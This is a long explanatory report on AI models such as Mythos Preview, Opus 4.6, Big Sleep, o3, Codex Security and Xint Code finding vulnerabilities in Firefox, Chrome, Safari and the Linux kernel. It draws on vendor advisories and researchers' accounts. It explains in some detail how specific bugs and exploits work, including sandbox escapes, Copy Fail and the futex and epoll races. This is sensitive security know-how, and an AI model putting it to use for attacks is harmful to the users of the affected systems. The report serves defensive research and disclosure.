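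Mozilla calls sandbox escapes "notoriously difficult to find with fuzzing", although it has had some success with new techniques. These attacks need malformed messages that a healthy content process never sends, but the model could send them because Mozilla let it rewrite that process. In one report, the model sent the parent process thousands of certificate hashes to slow a copying loop, which gave it more time to win a race against that loop and cause a use-after-free.

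The model also changed the test environment when a bug required it. One flaw appeared only after a user chose a colour in Firefox's colour picker, a step that Mozilla's tests could not automate, so the model altered the picker to simulate the choice. For another, it intercepted the system's network lookup functions to simulate a malicious DNS server, which supplies the addresses browsers use to find websites. Firefox's parent process then read past the end of a buffer and leaked some of its memory. A fuzzer could in principle find both flaws, but an engineer would first have to suspect the affected part of the browser in each case and build the right test setup for it.

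These twelve bugs don't show that fuzzing is obsolete. Mozilla chose them partly because they were impressive, so bugs that a fuzzer could have found are probably scarcer among them than among the 271. Some of the assertion failures that Opus 4.6 found earlier were of the kind that fuzzers commonly find.

### Defences that held, and what a high rating means

The models also failed at some attacks, notably their repeated attempts to tamper with the frozen prototypes in the parent process. Mozilla had frozen prototypes by default rather than repair each earlier prototype bug separately, which also closed the route for bugs that nobody had yet found. Its engineers found seeing this earlier work stop these attacks more rewarding than finding and fixing more bugs.

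Another structural defence, RLBox, did less well. Firefox runs some third-party libraries in this sandbox, which sits inside a single process and isolates a faulty library from the surrounding code. One of the twelve reports describes an escape that worked because Firefox did not fully check the values it copied from the library's side to the trusted side. Removing a dangerous ability altogether seems safer than checking every value that crosses a boundary, though this compares only one example of each. Mozilla has not published how many attempts the frozen prototypes stopped, and a more capable model might still find a way past them.

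Defences like these are the main reason a high rating does not mean a bug has a working exploit. Mozilla says one high or even critical bug is usually not enough to compromise Firefox, because an attacker needs to chain bugs together. The 180 high-rated bugs therefore can't be counted as 180 separate ways to take over a computer. Even with the sandbox removed, Opus 4.6 exploited only two of the bugs it had reported.

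Severity ratings can also be too low. In November 2026, OpenAI said that its model GPT-6 Cyber had shown 30 known Firefox issues to be more severe than previously reported, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Mozilla avoids many such mistakes by presuming that memory errors are exploitable, but someone still has to recognise that a symptom comes from a memory error.

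### Later Firefox releases

Mozilla kept finding bugs with AI after April. It shipped more fixes from the Mythos Preview search in versions 149.0.2, 150.0.1 and 150.0.2, and by autumn it was using models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It released more than seven times as many security fixes from February through October 2026 as in the same period of 2025, according to *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026), which summarizes a post by Mozilla engineer Bobby Holley.

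In October, Mozilla stopped using rollups. Its *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), dated 13 October, announces a separate advisory for every bug. Braun and Kerschbaumer, who work on Firefox security, explain that Mozilla made the change because it expected new rules for assigning CVEs. They also warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, since software makers do not have to assign CVEs to flaws they find themselves.

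CVE counts can be misleading. Firefox 159 fixed fewer flaws than Firefox 150 but had about four times as many CVEs. Mozilla released Firefox 159 on 27 October with fixes for 167 CVEs, of which 108 were rated high, 52 moderate and 7 low, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). Firefox 150 had only about 40 CVEs, but its three rollups alone contained 316 bugs.

The fall is mostly due to a shorter release cycle, however. OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 159* (2026) notes that Mozilla had halved the time between major releases to two weeks. Firefox 150's rollups covered about 80 bugs per week of its cycle, and Firefox 159's fixes covered slightly more than 80. The comparison is rough because it excludes Firefox 150's individual CVEs and the small updates between major releases, but it gives no sign that Mozilla was running out of bugs to fix six months after the first large batch.

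Separate advisories make the bugs easier to count but don't show which ones AI found. In the advisory for Firefox 158, Mozilla credits at least six high-rated flaws to Amy Burnett of OpenAI but doesn't name a model. Four are in the JavaScript engine or its JIT compiler, one is in WebAssembly and one is in the code that lays out text. Many other entries list the reporter only as "Mozilla", which could mean a fuzzer, an engineer reading code or the AI pipeline. The same is true of the single flaw in Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 159.0.1* (2026) and of both flaws in Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 160.0.1* (2026), which came out on 17 November.

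Some news outlets misreported how many of the flaws AI found. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) credits OpenAI's AI with finding all 167 flaws in its headline, but the article itself puts the number at "dozens".

When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, it said the model had helped find 81 previously unknown high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026). OpenAI sent Mozilla evidence, reproducible tests and proposed fixes, as InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) distinguishes Mozilla's "high" rating of the flaws from the "critical" rating that OpenAI gave the model's hacking ability in the same announcement.

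The 81 OpenAI bugs are harder to check than the 271 Mythos Preview bugs. Mozilla published a full account of the Mythos Preview bugs, with severity ratings and an explanation of how they fitted into its CVEs, whereas the total of 81 comes from OpenAI. Bot Mutiny repeats a report that Mozilla credited OpenAI in the Firefox 159 advisory, and the six credits in Firefox 158 show that Mozilla accepted at least some high-rated flaws from an OpenAI researcher. A reader could check whether the credits across releases add up to 81, but a match would not establish which model found each bug or how much Burnett and her colleagues contributed.

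### Hidden reports and the hand-picked sample

Outsiders learn very little about a flaw from an advisory. A typical entry lists the part of the browser, the kind of error, the severity, the reporter and a link to a bug report that most people cannot open. Mozilla usually waits several months before making the report public, which Braun and Kerschbaumer describe as a grace period that lasts until most users have received the update.

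In 2026 Mozilla went back to keeping regression tests private until the patch ships, Antipov reports. Engineers usually add such a test when they fix a bug, to check that it does not come back. The test has to trigger the old bug, so an attacker can use it to learn how the bug works. Holley also described a plan to release fixes for different layers of the browser at different times. An attacker who worked out a JavaScript engine flaw from a new patch would then not find another recent patch revealing a sandbox escape to combine with it. Mozilla had set no date for this by the end of October.

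Bugzilla, Mozilla's bug tracker, numbers reports in order, so outsiders can use a closed report's number to estimate roughly when it was filed. One of the two flaws fixed on 17 November has a lower number than several that Mozilla fixed on 13 October, which means it must have been reported at least five weeks before its fix reached users. The number doesn't show whether AI found the flaw or why the fix took that long.

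The twelve reports that Mozilla made public are the main exception to this secrecy, and they amount to less than 3% of the bugs it fixed in April. Mozilla tried to cover a range of browser components but called its selection "somewhat arbitrary". It also hoped the reports would persuade other developers to start using the models.

A sample chosen this way can show what kinds of bugs AI-assisted searching can find, but not how common they are. If one report describes a sandbox escape that depends on the bit pattern of a NaN, AI-assisted searching can find such a bug, whatever the other reports contain. Programmers can study the report and test the old version of Firefox. Four of the twelve involve a compromised content process attacking the parent, but this doesn't mean that a third of the 271 did.

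Mozilla also doesn't state in its list which model found each of the twelve bugs. It introduced them as examples from its recent fixes, and it had been using Opus 4.6 to hunt for sandbox escapes before it had Mythos Preview. The older model could therefore have found some of the most striking bugs.

A better sample should now be possible. By early December 2026, more than seven months had passed since Firefox 150, so under Mozilla's usual practice many of the bug reports behind its three rollups should be due to be made public. Researchers could draw fifty of these reports at random and record how many describe sandbox escapes, how old the bugs were and how many a fuzzer could plausibly have found.

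## Patched bugs in Chrome, Safari and WebAssembly runtimes

Most of the public evidence of AI-found bugs in Chrome and Safari comes from credit lines, the short notes in a security advisory that name whoever reported a flaw. Credit lines are much less informative than the bug reports Mozilla made public, but they show that several AI systems have found real flaws in these browsers.

### Credits to Big Sleep

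In August 2025, Google fixed an out-of-bounds write in Chrome's V8 engine and credited the discovery to Big Sleep, an AI tool developed by Google DeepMind and Project Zero, according to Paganini's *Google fixed Chrome flaw found by Big Sleep AI*. Another Chrome 139 update fixed a use-after-free in ANGLE, a graphics library. Hackread's *Google Big Sleep AI Tool Finds Critical Chrome Vulnerability* reports that Google rated this bug critical.

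Two more V8 flaws followed that autumn. BeyondMachines' *Google releases security update for Chrome patching high severity V8 engine flaws* describes one as an integer overflow, in which a calculation produces a number too large for the space set aside for it. Google gave no details of the other, according to BeyondMachines' *Google releases emergency security update for Chrome V8 Engine flaw*.

Big Sleep also found flaws in WebKit, the engine inside Safari. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Apple credited it with five in November 2025. Apple credited it with two more in *About the security content of Safari 26.2* (2025). Apple released Safari 26.2 on 12 December but added one of those two entries on 9 January, so a count made in December would have missed it. Apple also thanked Big Sleep for help with WebKit without naming a flaw, both in that advisory and in the Safari 26.1 advisory,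 which it posted to the Full Disclosure mailing list.

### Claude, Codex and GLM in Apple's advisories

Other AI systems began to appear in Apple's credits in 2026. Apple's *About the security content of Safari 26.5* (2026) credits a use-after-free to "Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini with Claude, Anthropic". The next two advisories, *About the security content of Safari 26.5.2* (2026) and *About the security content of Safari 26.6* (2026), also credit the two researchers.

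OpenAI has more credits. Apple names Codex Security, OpenAI's AI agent for finding flaws, in the credits for three CVEs in Safari 26.5.2 and nine of the 21 in *About the security content of Safari 26.6.1* (2026). Two other credits include "Using GLM From Z.AI"; GLM is a family of Chinese models.

These four advisories list 83 different CVEs, and 17 of them name an AI system. The table gives a selection, together with Big Sleep's main findings.

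| CVE | Component | Error | Severity or stated effect | Fixed | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-9132 | V8 | Out-of-bounds write | High | August 2025 | Big Sleep |
| CVE-2025-9478 | ANGLE | Use-after-free | Critical | August 2025 | Big Sleep |
| CVE-2025-10891 | V8 | Integer overflow | High | September 2025 | Big Sleep |
| CVE-2025-12036 | V8 | Not disclosed | High | October 2025 | Big Sleep |
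| CVE-2025-43429 | WebKit | Buffer overflow | Crash | November 2025 | Big Sleep |
| CVE-2025-46299 | WebKit | Uninitialised memory | Leak of the app's internal state | 12 December 2025 | Big Sleep |
| CVE-2026-28942 | WebKit | Use-after-free | Crash | 13 May 2026 | Claude |
| CVE-2026-43715 | WebKit | Use-after-free | Memory corruption | 29 June 2026 | Claude |
| CVE-2026-43745 | WebKit | Out-of-bounds write | Crash | 29 June 2026 | Codex Security |
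| CVE-2026-43663 | WebKit | Not specified | Crash | 29 June 2026 | GLM |
| CVE-2026-64757 | WebKit | Memory corruption | Crash | 27 July 2026 | Claude |
| CVE-2026-65334 | WebKit | Memory corruption | Crash | 18 August 2026 | Codex Security |

In these advisories, Apple gives a flaw's effect, usually a crash, but does not rate its severity. A skilled attacker may be able to do far more with a use-after-free than the listed effect suggests. Apple also files flaws in JavaScriptCore, Safari's JavaScript engine, under "WebKit", so most entries do not show whether the engine or another part of WebKit contained the flaw.

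### A number that V8 mistook for something else

*Journey to Root, Episode I*, by the security firm Calif, explains one AI-assisted V8 finding in detail. The flaw was in Maglev, one of V8's JIT compilers.

V8 can store a small whole number directly, but it stores any other number in a separate object and keeps a pointer to that object. When a script saves a value in a place that has so far held only small whole numbers, Maglev normally adds a check that the new value is also stored directly. It left out this check if it had already determined the number's value and that value was small enough. But a small number such as 11 can still be in a separate object, for example because the script took it from a list of fractional numbers. Without the check, Maglev treated the pointer to that object as a directly stored number.

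V8's garbage collector usually saves time by examining only recent objects. It relies on a list of where older objects point to recent ones, and compiled code has to update that list whenever it stores such a pointer. The Maglev compiler left out this update because it had wrongly classified the pointer as a number. The collector then freed an object that was still in use, which gave the attacker a use-after-free.

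This flaw let an attacker read and write memory inside the V8 sandbox, but not outside it. Calif needed two more flaws to run its own code in Chrome's renderer, and another two to take over the graphics process, which is itself restricted.

Three people worked on the chain part-time for about three months, using Gemini, Claude and Codex, and Google paid them $117,000 in bounties. The researcher who found the bugs had almost no background in browser research. The team chose what information to give the models, asked them for shortlists of possible bugs and argued over each candidate with them. Claude and Codex did most of the tedious work of arranging memory so that the exploit ran reliably, but Claude could not move the exploit from V8's test program into Chrome until a researcher gave it a hint. Carlini and colleagues describe far less human involvement in most of Mythos Preview's findings,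 where nobody stepped in after the first prompt.

### A 13-year-old sandbox escape

In early 2026 Google built a harness that used its Gemini models to search all of Chrome, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). One of its findings was a sandbox escape that had been in the code for more than 13 years.

Chrome allows its parent process, called the browser process, to read files on the user's disk, but it does not allow renderers to do so. Because of a flaw, an attacker who controlled a renderer could trick the browser process into reading those files. SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace* identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-3545 and describes it as insufficient data validation in the code for navigation, which moves the browser from one page to another. Neither Google nor SecurityWeek explains which check was missing.

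The fix probably dates from March, although SecurityWeek places it in Chrome 145 in early May. Chrome had already reached version 149 by June, and the timeline in ThreatCluster's *AI Models Exploit Chrome V8 with High Success Rate* lists the CVE as published on 4 March.

The flaw appears to be a logic bug, since the browser process had access to the file but should have refused to read it. The models in Google's harness, unlike those in Mozilla's, read the source code without running it. A second "critic" agent reviews the findings using files in which Chrome's developers describe what each part of the code may trust. A separate system then tests any proof of concept. Google says the harness produces fewer false positives than its earlier tools but gives no figures, so it is hard to compare this approach with making the model run its own tests.

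### Standalone WebAssembly runtimes

Isolation can fail in a similar way outside the browser. A standalone WebAssembly runtime gives each program its own block of memory and keeps the program inside it. The program cannot open a file or a network connection directly, so it calls the runtime, which does this in ordinary machine code with access to all the memory of the process. If that code writes past the end of a buffer, it can damage memory that belongs to the runtime or to another program it is hosting. A malicious program that can control such a write may be able to take over the process meant to contain it.

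Anthropic lists a critical out-of-bounds write in wasm-micro-runtime (GitHub advisory GHSA-wj3p-xhqm-pffc) among its published findings. The only description given is "Heap-buffer-overflow in posix.c:2253". A file with that name would normally handle requests to the operating system, so the error is probably in the exposed part of the runtime. "Heap-buffer-overflow" is AddressSanitizer's term, which suggests that the evidence was a sanitizer crash. The entry does not show whether a WebAssembly program could cause the overflow, or whether anyone built an exploit.

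Writing a runtime in a memory-safe language, which prevents most invalid memory access, reduces the danger but cannot remove it. Carlini and colleagues describe an out-of-bounds write in a virtual machine monitor, a program that keeps several simulated computers (guests) apart on one real machine (the host). Its developers had used a memory-safe language, but code that interacts with hardware has to bypass the language's protections, and the flaw was in such code. A malicious guest could write into the host's memory, although Mythos Preview failed to turn this into a working exploit.

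### How many more bugs Google and Apple fixed

Chrome's fix counts rose sharply in the spring of 2026. Google's advisories from late March and early April each listed a handful of flaws that Google had found itself. That number rose to 16 on 15 April, 21 on 28 April and 100 on 5 May, according to SecurityWeek's *Google’s Surge in Chrome Vulnerability Discoveries Likely Driven by AI*. Chrome 149 and 150, both released in June, together fixed 1,072 security bugs, compared with 1,036 in the previous 23 versions combined (Сизов, 2026, *Завдяки штучному інтелекту*). The average per version rose from about 45 to 536.

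SecurityWeek inferred in May that AI was behind the rise, and Google confirmed it in July. Google's models find vulnerabilities and also write candidate fixes for most of them, so some of the June total may be a backlog that Google could finally clear. The numbers have fallen since. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) lists 370 fixes for Chrome 151 in July, and Google listed 230 for Chrome 153 in September. Google was moving to a new version every two weeks at the time, so the fall does not necessarily mean that its models were finding fewer bugs.

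Google does not say how many of the fixes came from AI. Outside researchers sent it more reports by March than in all of 2025, and many of them presumably used AI too. According to a post on longform.social, Google itself found 371 of the 429 flaws fixed in Chrome 149, but that figure would include bugs found by its fuzzers. A model found Mozilla's `<legend>` bug, which depended on interactions between distant parts of the code, but Google still considers fuzzing especially good at finding bugs of that kind.

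Safari's CVE counts rose much less than Chrome's. Safari 26.2 fixed 13 CVEs in December 2025, and the four advisories from May to August 2026 list 21, 31, 11 and 21. The differences between months mean little because Apple brought some fixes forward from later versions. Across all its products, Apple had fixed 482 flaws in 2026 by about the end of July, according to an independent tally that Сизов cites. Apple was on course to match or exceed its 2025 total, but with no surge comparable to Chrome's.

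Apple has talked about AI mainly as a reason to ship fixes sooner. MacRumors' *Apple Released iOS 26.5.2 Security Fixes Early to Thwart AI-Assisted Hacks* (2026) reports that Apple released the June fixes early because attackers can use AI to build hacking tools faster. Six Colors (2026) reported that Apple also uses frontier models to look for flaws in its own products. AppleInsider's *Apple is delivering security updates faster to beat AI hackers* notes that Apple had not said whether it had evidence that AI was used to discover the flaws it fixed that day. The credits partly answer that question, since they name an AI system for five of the Safari flaws.

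### What a credit line leaves out

The difference between Chrome and Safari may partly reflect what each company publishes. Google says it discloses every security bug that reaches the stable version of Chrome, including those it finds itself. Apple's four advisories from May to August credit no flaws to Apple, and only two CVEs have no credit. If Apple is finding many Safari bugs with its models, it must be fixing most of them without assigning a CVE, as software makers are free to do. Google's count is also incomplete, because its promise to disclose doesn't cover vulnerabilities caught before they reach users. Its AI checks on new code blocked more than 20 of these in May.

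Google's credits have also become less specific. In 2025 it named Big Sleep, but in 2026, as its AI findings multiplied, its release notes listed critical flaws as "Reported by Google". Chrome 153 fixed two critical use-after-free bugs in WebGL, which lets web pages draw 3D graphics. Google credited one to the researcher Lexi Groves and the other to itself, and neither credit indicates whether AI found the bug.

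Apple's credits are inconsistent in a different way. Apple credits Amy Burnett of OpenAI with four of the June flaws but names Codex Security beside her for only three. It credits several flaws to Calif's staff without mentioning AI, although Calif uses AI heavily in its work on Chrome. It credits another to a member of Nvidia's "AI Red Team", but the team's name isn't evidence that AI found the bug. AI therefore probably helped find more than the roughly one-fifth of Safari flaws whose credits name an AI system.

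A credit also doesn't show how much a person contributed. "With Claude" could describe a model that ran unattended overnight or a three-month collaboration like Calif's. When several finders share a credit, as Big Sleep and the researcher Nan Wang did in December 2025, readers can't tell whether they worked together or found the same bug separately.

Credits give the least information about exploits. Apple discloses when it knows of a report that attackers may have used a flaw, as it did for two WebKit bugs in Safari 26.2, but it does not mention exploits that a finder built privately. For example, an ordinary advisory entry for the Maglev flaw would not show that it was the first step in Calif's working attack.

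### The claim about every major browser

In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview had found and exploited vulnerabilities in every major web browser. None of the exploited flaws had been patched at the time. In several browsers the model had found ways to read and write memory without help, and the researchers then worked with it to make the attacks more serious. One attack let a malicious website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank, and another reached the operating system's kernel.

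Published fixes now support part of this claim. Mozilla confirmed that Mythos Preview had found hundreds of flaws in Firefox. The three Safari flaws credited to Nasr and Carlini also fit the claim well, because both men helped write the April assessment and Apple fixed the flaws after it appeared. However, Apple's credits identify the model only as "Claude", so an older model could have found them.

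The claim about Chrome is harder to check. Anthropic's public list had no entry for Chrome or V8 on 2 November, but this is weak evidence against the claim, because the list also omitted the three WebKit flaws that Apple had already published. The researchers also reported exploits for unnamed closed-source browsers.

These fixes support the claim that the model found vulnerabilities. The claim that it exploited them is still unconfirmed, because the Firefox and Safari advisories don't link any specific CVE to one of the April exploits. Anthropic could show the link by publishing the exploits, but in April it released only hash commitments, which are fingerprints of the documents describing the exploits.

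## Patched bugs in the Linux kernel

The public record of AI-found flaws is more detailed for the Linux kernel than for Chrome or Safari, because several people who found kernel flaws have published their reports to the maintainers, including what they asked the model to do and what they checked themselves.

### A file-server flaw found with o3

In spring 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan was looking for vulnerabilities in ksmbd, a part of the kernel that shares files over a network. He had found a use-after-free in the login procedure by reading the code, and wanted to know whether OpenAI's o3 model could find it too. Heelan (2025) describes in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* how the model also reported a flaw he had not known about.

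The new flaw was in ksmbd's code for logging off. A client can attach two connections to the same login session. When the client logged off on one connection, ksmbd waited for that connection's requests to finish and then released the record of the user, even though requests on the other connection could still be using it. Kernel code is supposed to count the references to a shared object and release it only when the count reaches zero, but ksmbd kept no such count for the user record.

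According to o3's report, an attacker could use the flaw over the network to corrupt kernel memory and run code in the kernel, or at least crash it. Heelan describes no exploit, so the possibility of running code is o3's estimate. He also doesn't say when the flaw was introduced, but it can't be older than ksmbd, which joined the kernel in 2021.

The model could not use tools or run code. Heelan chose about 12,000 lines of code for it to read, explained what the server does and which parties are untrusted, and told it to look for use-after-free errors. He ran the same query 100 times as an experiment and came across the new flaw while reading the answers. He estimated that there was about one useful report for every fifty useless ones, so the discovery depended on an expert willing to read them all.

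A commenter on the post objected that the result was unsurprising, because the new flaw closely resembled the one Heelan was using as a test. The objection is fair, since both flaws release the same user record too early and the prompt named the type of error. But o3 had also identified a problem that Heelan had overlooked. He had proposed fixing the login flaw by clearing the pointer to the record after releasing it. The logoff code already did that and was still vulnerable, because the other connection could use the record after it was released but before the pointer was cleared. When Heelan went back to o3's reports on the login flaw, he found this problem described in some of them and his own mistake in others.

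### The NFS flaw and Carlini's search

By early 2026, a model could search the whole kernel unsupervised. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used a short script that ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 once for every file in the kernel's source. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, an article about a talk he gave, reproduces a similar script. In the prompt, he told the model that it was taking part in a security competition, suggested one file to look at, and asked it to write down the most serious flaw.

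The best-known result was a bug in the kernel's NFS server, another service for sharing files. The server keeps a copy of its last reply to a client in case it has to send the reply again. Its developers set aside 112 bytes for this copy, enough for the reply to a request to open a file, and added file locking later. When the server refuses a lock because another client already holds it, the reply includes the holder's name, which the holder can make up to 1,024 bytes long. The whole reply can then reach 1,056 bytes, and the server copied it into the 112-byte space without checking the length.

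Anthropic's *ANT-2026-M3T0RBQ8*, the company's published record of the flaw, includes Carlini's email to the maintainers. An attacker with network access to the server could overwrite 944 bytes of kernel memory with data of their choice, without logging in. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31402*, this could let the attacker run code or crash the machine. As evidence, Carlini sent a program that triggered the overflow and a KASAN report of the resulting bad write, but he did not send an exploit.

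The flaw was probably slightly younger than 23 years. The article dates it to March 2003, but the code change it quotes is from 22 September 2003 and came with a message that locking would be added "soon". The 112-byte limit was harmless until locking was added. Layton (2026), in *[PATCH] nfsd*, suspects that the flaw arrived with the locking code, and says it is older than the kernel's move to the version-control system git in 2005, so it had been in the kernel for more than twenty years.

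Opus 4.6 found the flaw and drew the diagrams of network messages that Carlini used to explain it. Carlini reproduced the flaw and wrote the email himself. Layton wrote the fix, which skips the copy when a reply is too long for the buffer. He decided against a larger buffer because every client record would have needed one. Carlini then tested the fix.

Carlini said in his talk that he had not reported several hundred more kernel crashes because he had not had time to check them. The article lists four other kernel flaws that he had reported or fixed by then. One of them, in ksmbd, is almost the same mistake that o3 had found a year earlier. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-14WRNADB* explains that a logoff on one connection waited only for that connection's requests, then released the settings of a shared folder that requests on the other connection were still using. Whoever fixed the 2025 flaw evidently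 left the same error in the neighbouring code.

Anthropic found the shared-folder flaw in ksmbd by reading the code and had not reproduced it when it published the record. The same is true of another ksmbd flaw on the list, described in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-M8R2AWBV*. The kernel's developers still accepted Carlini's fix for the shared-folder flaw, so a patch does not prove that anyone has triggered the bug. It is also not certain which model found the shared-folder flaw, because Anthropic credits Mythos Preview, while the article says that Carlini found all these bugs with Opus 4.6.

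### Copy Fail

Linux keeps copies of recently used files in memory, in the page cache, and programs normally read those copies instead of the disk. A user who can only read a file must not be able to change either version, but Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) let an ordinary user change the cached copy of any file they could read, four bytes at a time. Some programs, such as `su`, always start with root's powers, so an attacker could become root by changing the cached copy of one of them.

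*Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) traces the flaw to changes made in three different years. In 2011 developers added a decryption routine called authencesn, which used its caller's output buffer as scratch space. Only the kernel itself used the routine at the time, so this did no harm. In 2015 developers gave ordinary programs access to routines of this kind and let them pass in a file's cached pages directly instead of a copy. That year authencesn also began to write four bytes past the end of its output, but input and output were still separate, so those bytes did not reach the cached file.

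In 2017 an optimisation attached part of the input to the end of the output buffer. As a result, the four extra bytes ended up in the cached file. Each change was reasonable by itself, and no documented rule required such routines to stay inside the output area. The fix undoes the 2017 optimisation.

Copy Fail is a logic bug, so KASAN would have had no reason to report the write: the cached file is properly allocated memory.

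Copy Fail was so serious because its exploit was very reliable. The exploit involves no race and never uses a kernel address, so KASLR is no obstacle. Most kernel exploits have to win a race or know where some piece of kernel data is in memory, which differs between kernel versions, and a wrong guess can crash the machine. Exploits for Dirty Cow, a Linux flaw from 2016, often needed several attempts and sometimes caused crashes. The same 732-byte Copy Fail script gave root access on Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat Enterprise Linux and SUSE, and an attacker could use it without understanding the kernel.

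Containers, which cloud providers often use to keep customers' programs apart on one machine, did not protect against the attack either, because they share the machine's kernel and page cache. The attack also left the file on the disk unchanged, so an investigator who later examined the disk would find nothing wrong with the file.

Xint Code's *Copy Fail*, the promotional site for the flaw, says that the script "roots every Linux distribution shipped since 2017". This goes beyond the evidence, because the finders tested four distributions, all with recent kernels. The script also needs Python 3.10, which came out in 2021, so a system installed in 2017 would have the flaw but could not run the script without a newer Python. According to Jaeyoung Chung's account, which Schaumann posted, Android is not affected because it never loads the necessary kernel module. Administrators of other systems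 could disable the module until they had a patch.

### What the hour of scanning covered

A scan by Xint Code, an AI tool made by the security company Theori, found Copy Fail. According to Xint Code's site, this took "about an hour of scan time" and one operator prompt. The hour does not include the human research before the scan.

Theori researcher Taeyang Lee had already studied how ordinary programs can reach the kernel's cryptographic code. He did this for kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays for Linux kernel exploits. He had realised a program could feed cached pages of a file into this code, and he suspected researchers had not looked hard enough for bugs there.

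Lee's insight went into the prompt, which Im prints in full. The instruction was to examine all the cryptographic code that ordinary programs can reach. The prompt also included "one key observation": the system call `splice()` can pass this code references to the cached pages of read-only files, including programs that run as root. The tool therefore started with the right part of the kernel to search, the attacker's way in, and the data worth corrupting.

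It still had to find a routine that wrote outside its output area and recognise that the 2017 optimisation had put cached pages there. This was a substantial contribution, since nobody had made the connection in nine years, but the task was much narrower than finding a root exploit somewhere in Linux.

The hour also excludes the time spent checking the finding and writing the exploit, which Theori does not give. Nor does Theori give the number of false reports in the scan or the results of any scan without Lee's observation. Running the tool again on the same code without the sentence about `splice()` would show how much the hint mattered. The scan found other serious flaws, including another privilege escalation, so it was not a search for one bug whose location Lee already knew. Im's article describes the division of work more candidly than the promotional site does. It credits Lee with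 the starting point and describes a workflow in which a researcher chooses what to attack and the tool analyses it.

### The futex and epoll flaws

In late March 2026, Carlini reported two more flaws to the kernel's maintainers, both with working exploits. One (CVE-2026-31554) was a recent flaw in the kernel's handling of futexes, which let one thread sleep until another wakes it. The kernel keeps tables of waiting threads. Since May 2025, a process has been able to have a private table, which the kernel frees when the process exits.

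A process could also move a waiting thread from one futex to another, and the kernel did not stop it from moving another process's thread into its own private table. If the first process then exited, the kernel freed the table while the other process still had a pointer into it. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-1BCAFJCC*, this broke an assumption written in a comment in the kernel's code, that both tables belong to the same process.

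When the other process stopped waiting, the kernel changed a number in the freed memory. Carlini's exploit used this to make the cached copy of a read-only file writable, the same result attackers got from Dirty Pipe, a well-known 2022 flaw. It then gained root on an unmodified pre-release version of Ubuntu 26. The exploit did not need to win a race or know a kernel address, but the flaw existed only in kernels from the previous ten months.

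Carlini told the maintainers that a language model had found the flaw and that he had validated it and written the email. He said he had relied on the model even more for the exploit, and had checked only that running it gave him root. KASAN had not reported the bad access in his tests, and he did not know why, so he pointed to a diagnostic message showing that a thread was still in the table when the kernel freed it.

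The model correctly identified the flaw and also wrote a patch, which emptied the table before the kernel freed it. Carlini said he was "way out of my depth" in judging the patch. The kernel's developers chose a simpler and better fix that stops the kernel from moving a thread between two futexes of different types, so the dangerous situation never arises.

The epoll flaw (CVE-2026-43074) was a race condition. One epoll object can watch another, so before the kernel adds a new link, it follows the existing lists of watchers to check that the chain isn't too long. Linux lets code read these lists without locking them, but code that removes an entry must wait for current readers to finish before freeing its memory. The kernel followed this rule for the list entries but immediately freed the epoll objects they pointed to. If another thread closed one of these objects during the check, the kernel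 could write into freed memory.

An attacker could choose where this write went but not what it wrote. Carlini's exploit aimed it at the kernel's record of the user's permissions and repeated it until the value written happened to turn on a powerful one. According to Anthropic's record, this led to root in about 20 seconds. The exploit needed two other flaws to learn the necessary addresses, and one of them already had a fix. Carlini ran it on a kernel he had compiled himself with an optional feature turned on, and the exploit contained an address he had to update for each build. It proved the flaw was dangerous, but it was much further than Copy Fail from being usable by an unskilled attacker on any machine.

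Sources disagree about the epoll flaw's age. Carlini thought a change from July 2025 had introduced it, which would make it eight months old when he reported it. Chung attributes it to a change from April 2023.

### Bad Epoll, the race that Mythos Preview missed

Bad Epoll (CVE-2026-46242), the race that Chung found in the same code, also dates from the April 2023 change. When a program closes two linked epoll objects at the same time, one thread can free an object while another thread is still writing to it. Chung's exploit used this to gain root access and worked 99% of the time on one of the two kernels he targeted and 98% on the other.

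Bad Epoll was in some ways the more valuable flaw for an attacker. According to Schaumann's copy of Chung's account, it can be triggered from inside Chrome's renderer sandbox, which blocks access to almost every other kernel bug. It also affects recent Android devices, although Chung had not finished an Android exploit by July. Administrators cannot disable epoll, because the whole system depends on it.

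Chung attributes the discovery of CVE-2026-43074 to Mythos Preview and infers that the model must have examined the surrounding code closely, since it is only about 2,500 lines long. He suggests two reasons why the model missed Bad Epoll. The six-instruction window makes the necessary order of events hard to imagine, even for someone looking at the faulty code. The model may also have lacked evidence, because KASAN usually does not report Bad Epoll once the other race is fixed. Both reasons are conjecture, and Chung writes that "we cannot know exactly why" the model missed the bug.

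Chung's explanation about KASAN has a weakness. Carlini reported the other epoll race on 29 March, before its fix entered the main kernel on 2 April, so the search that found it ran on unfixed code, where KASAN might have had more to report. The explanation fits better if Mythos Preview searched the code again after the fix.

The model's instructions may also have led it to stop after finding one race. The script from Carlini's talk asked for the most serious flaw in each file, but Anthropic has not published the prompt for the epoll search, so this is also a guess.

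Whatever the reason, a successful search of a small piece of code did not mean the code was safe. Chung had reported Bad Epoll to the maintainers in February, before Anthropic reported its own epoll flaw, but their first patch did not fully fix Chung's bug.

### Local chains and remote attacks

In their April 2026 assessment, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found many previously unknown memory errors in the Linux kernel, many of which an attacker could trigger over a network. After several thousand scans, however, it had not managed to exploit any of the errors that could be triggered remotely. The researchers attributed this to the kernel's several layers of defence.

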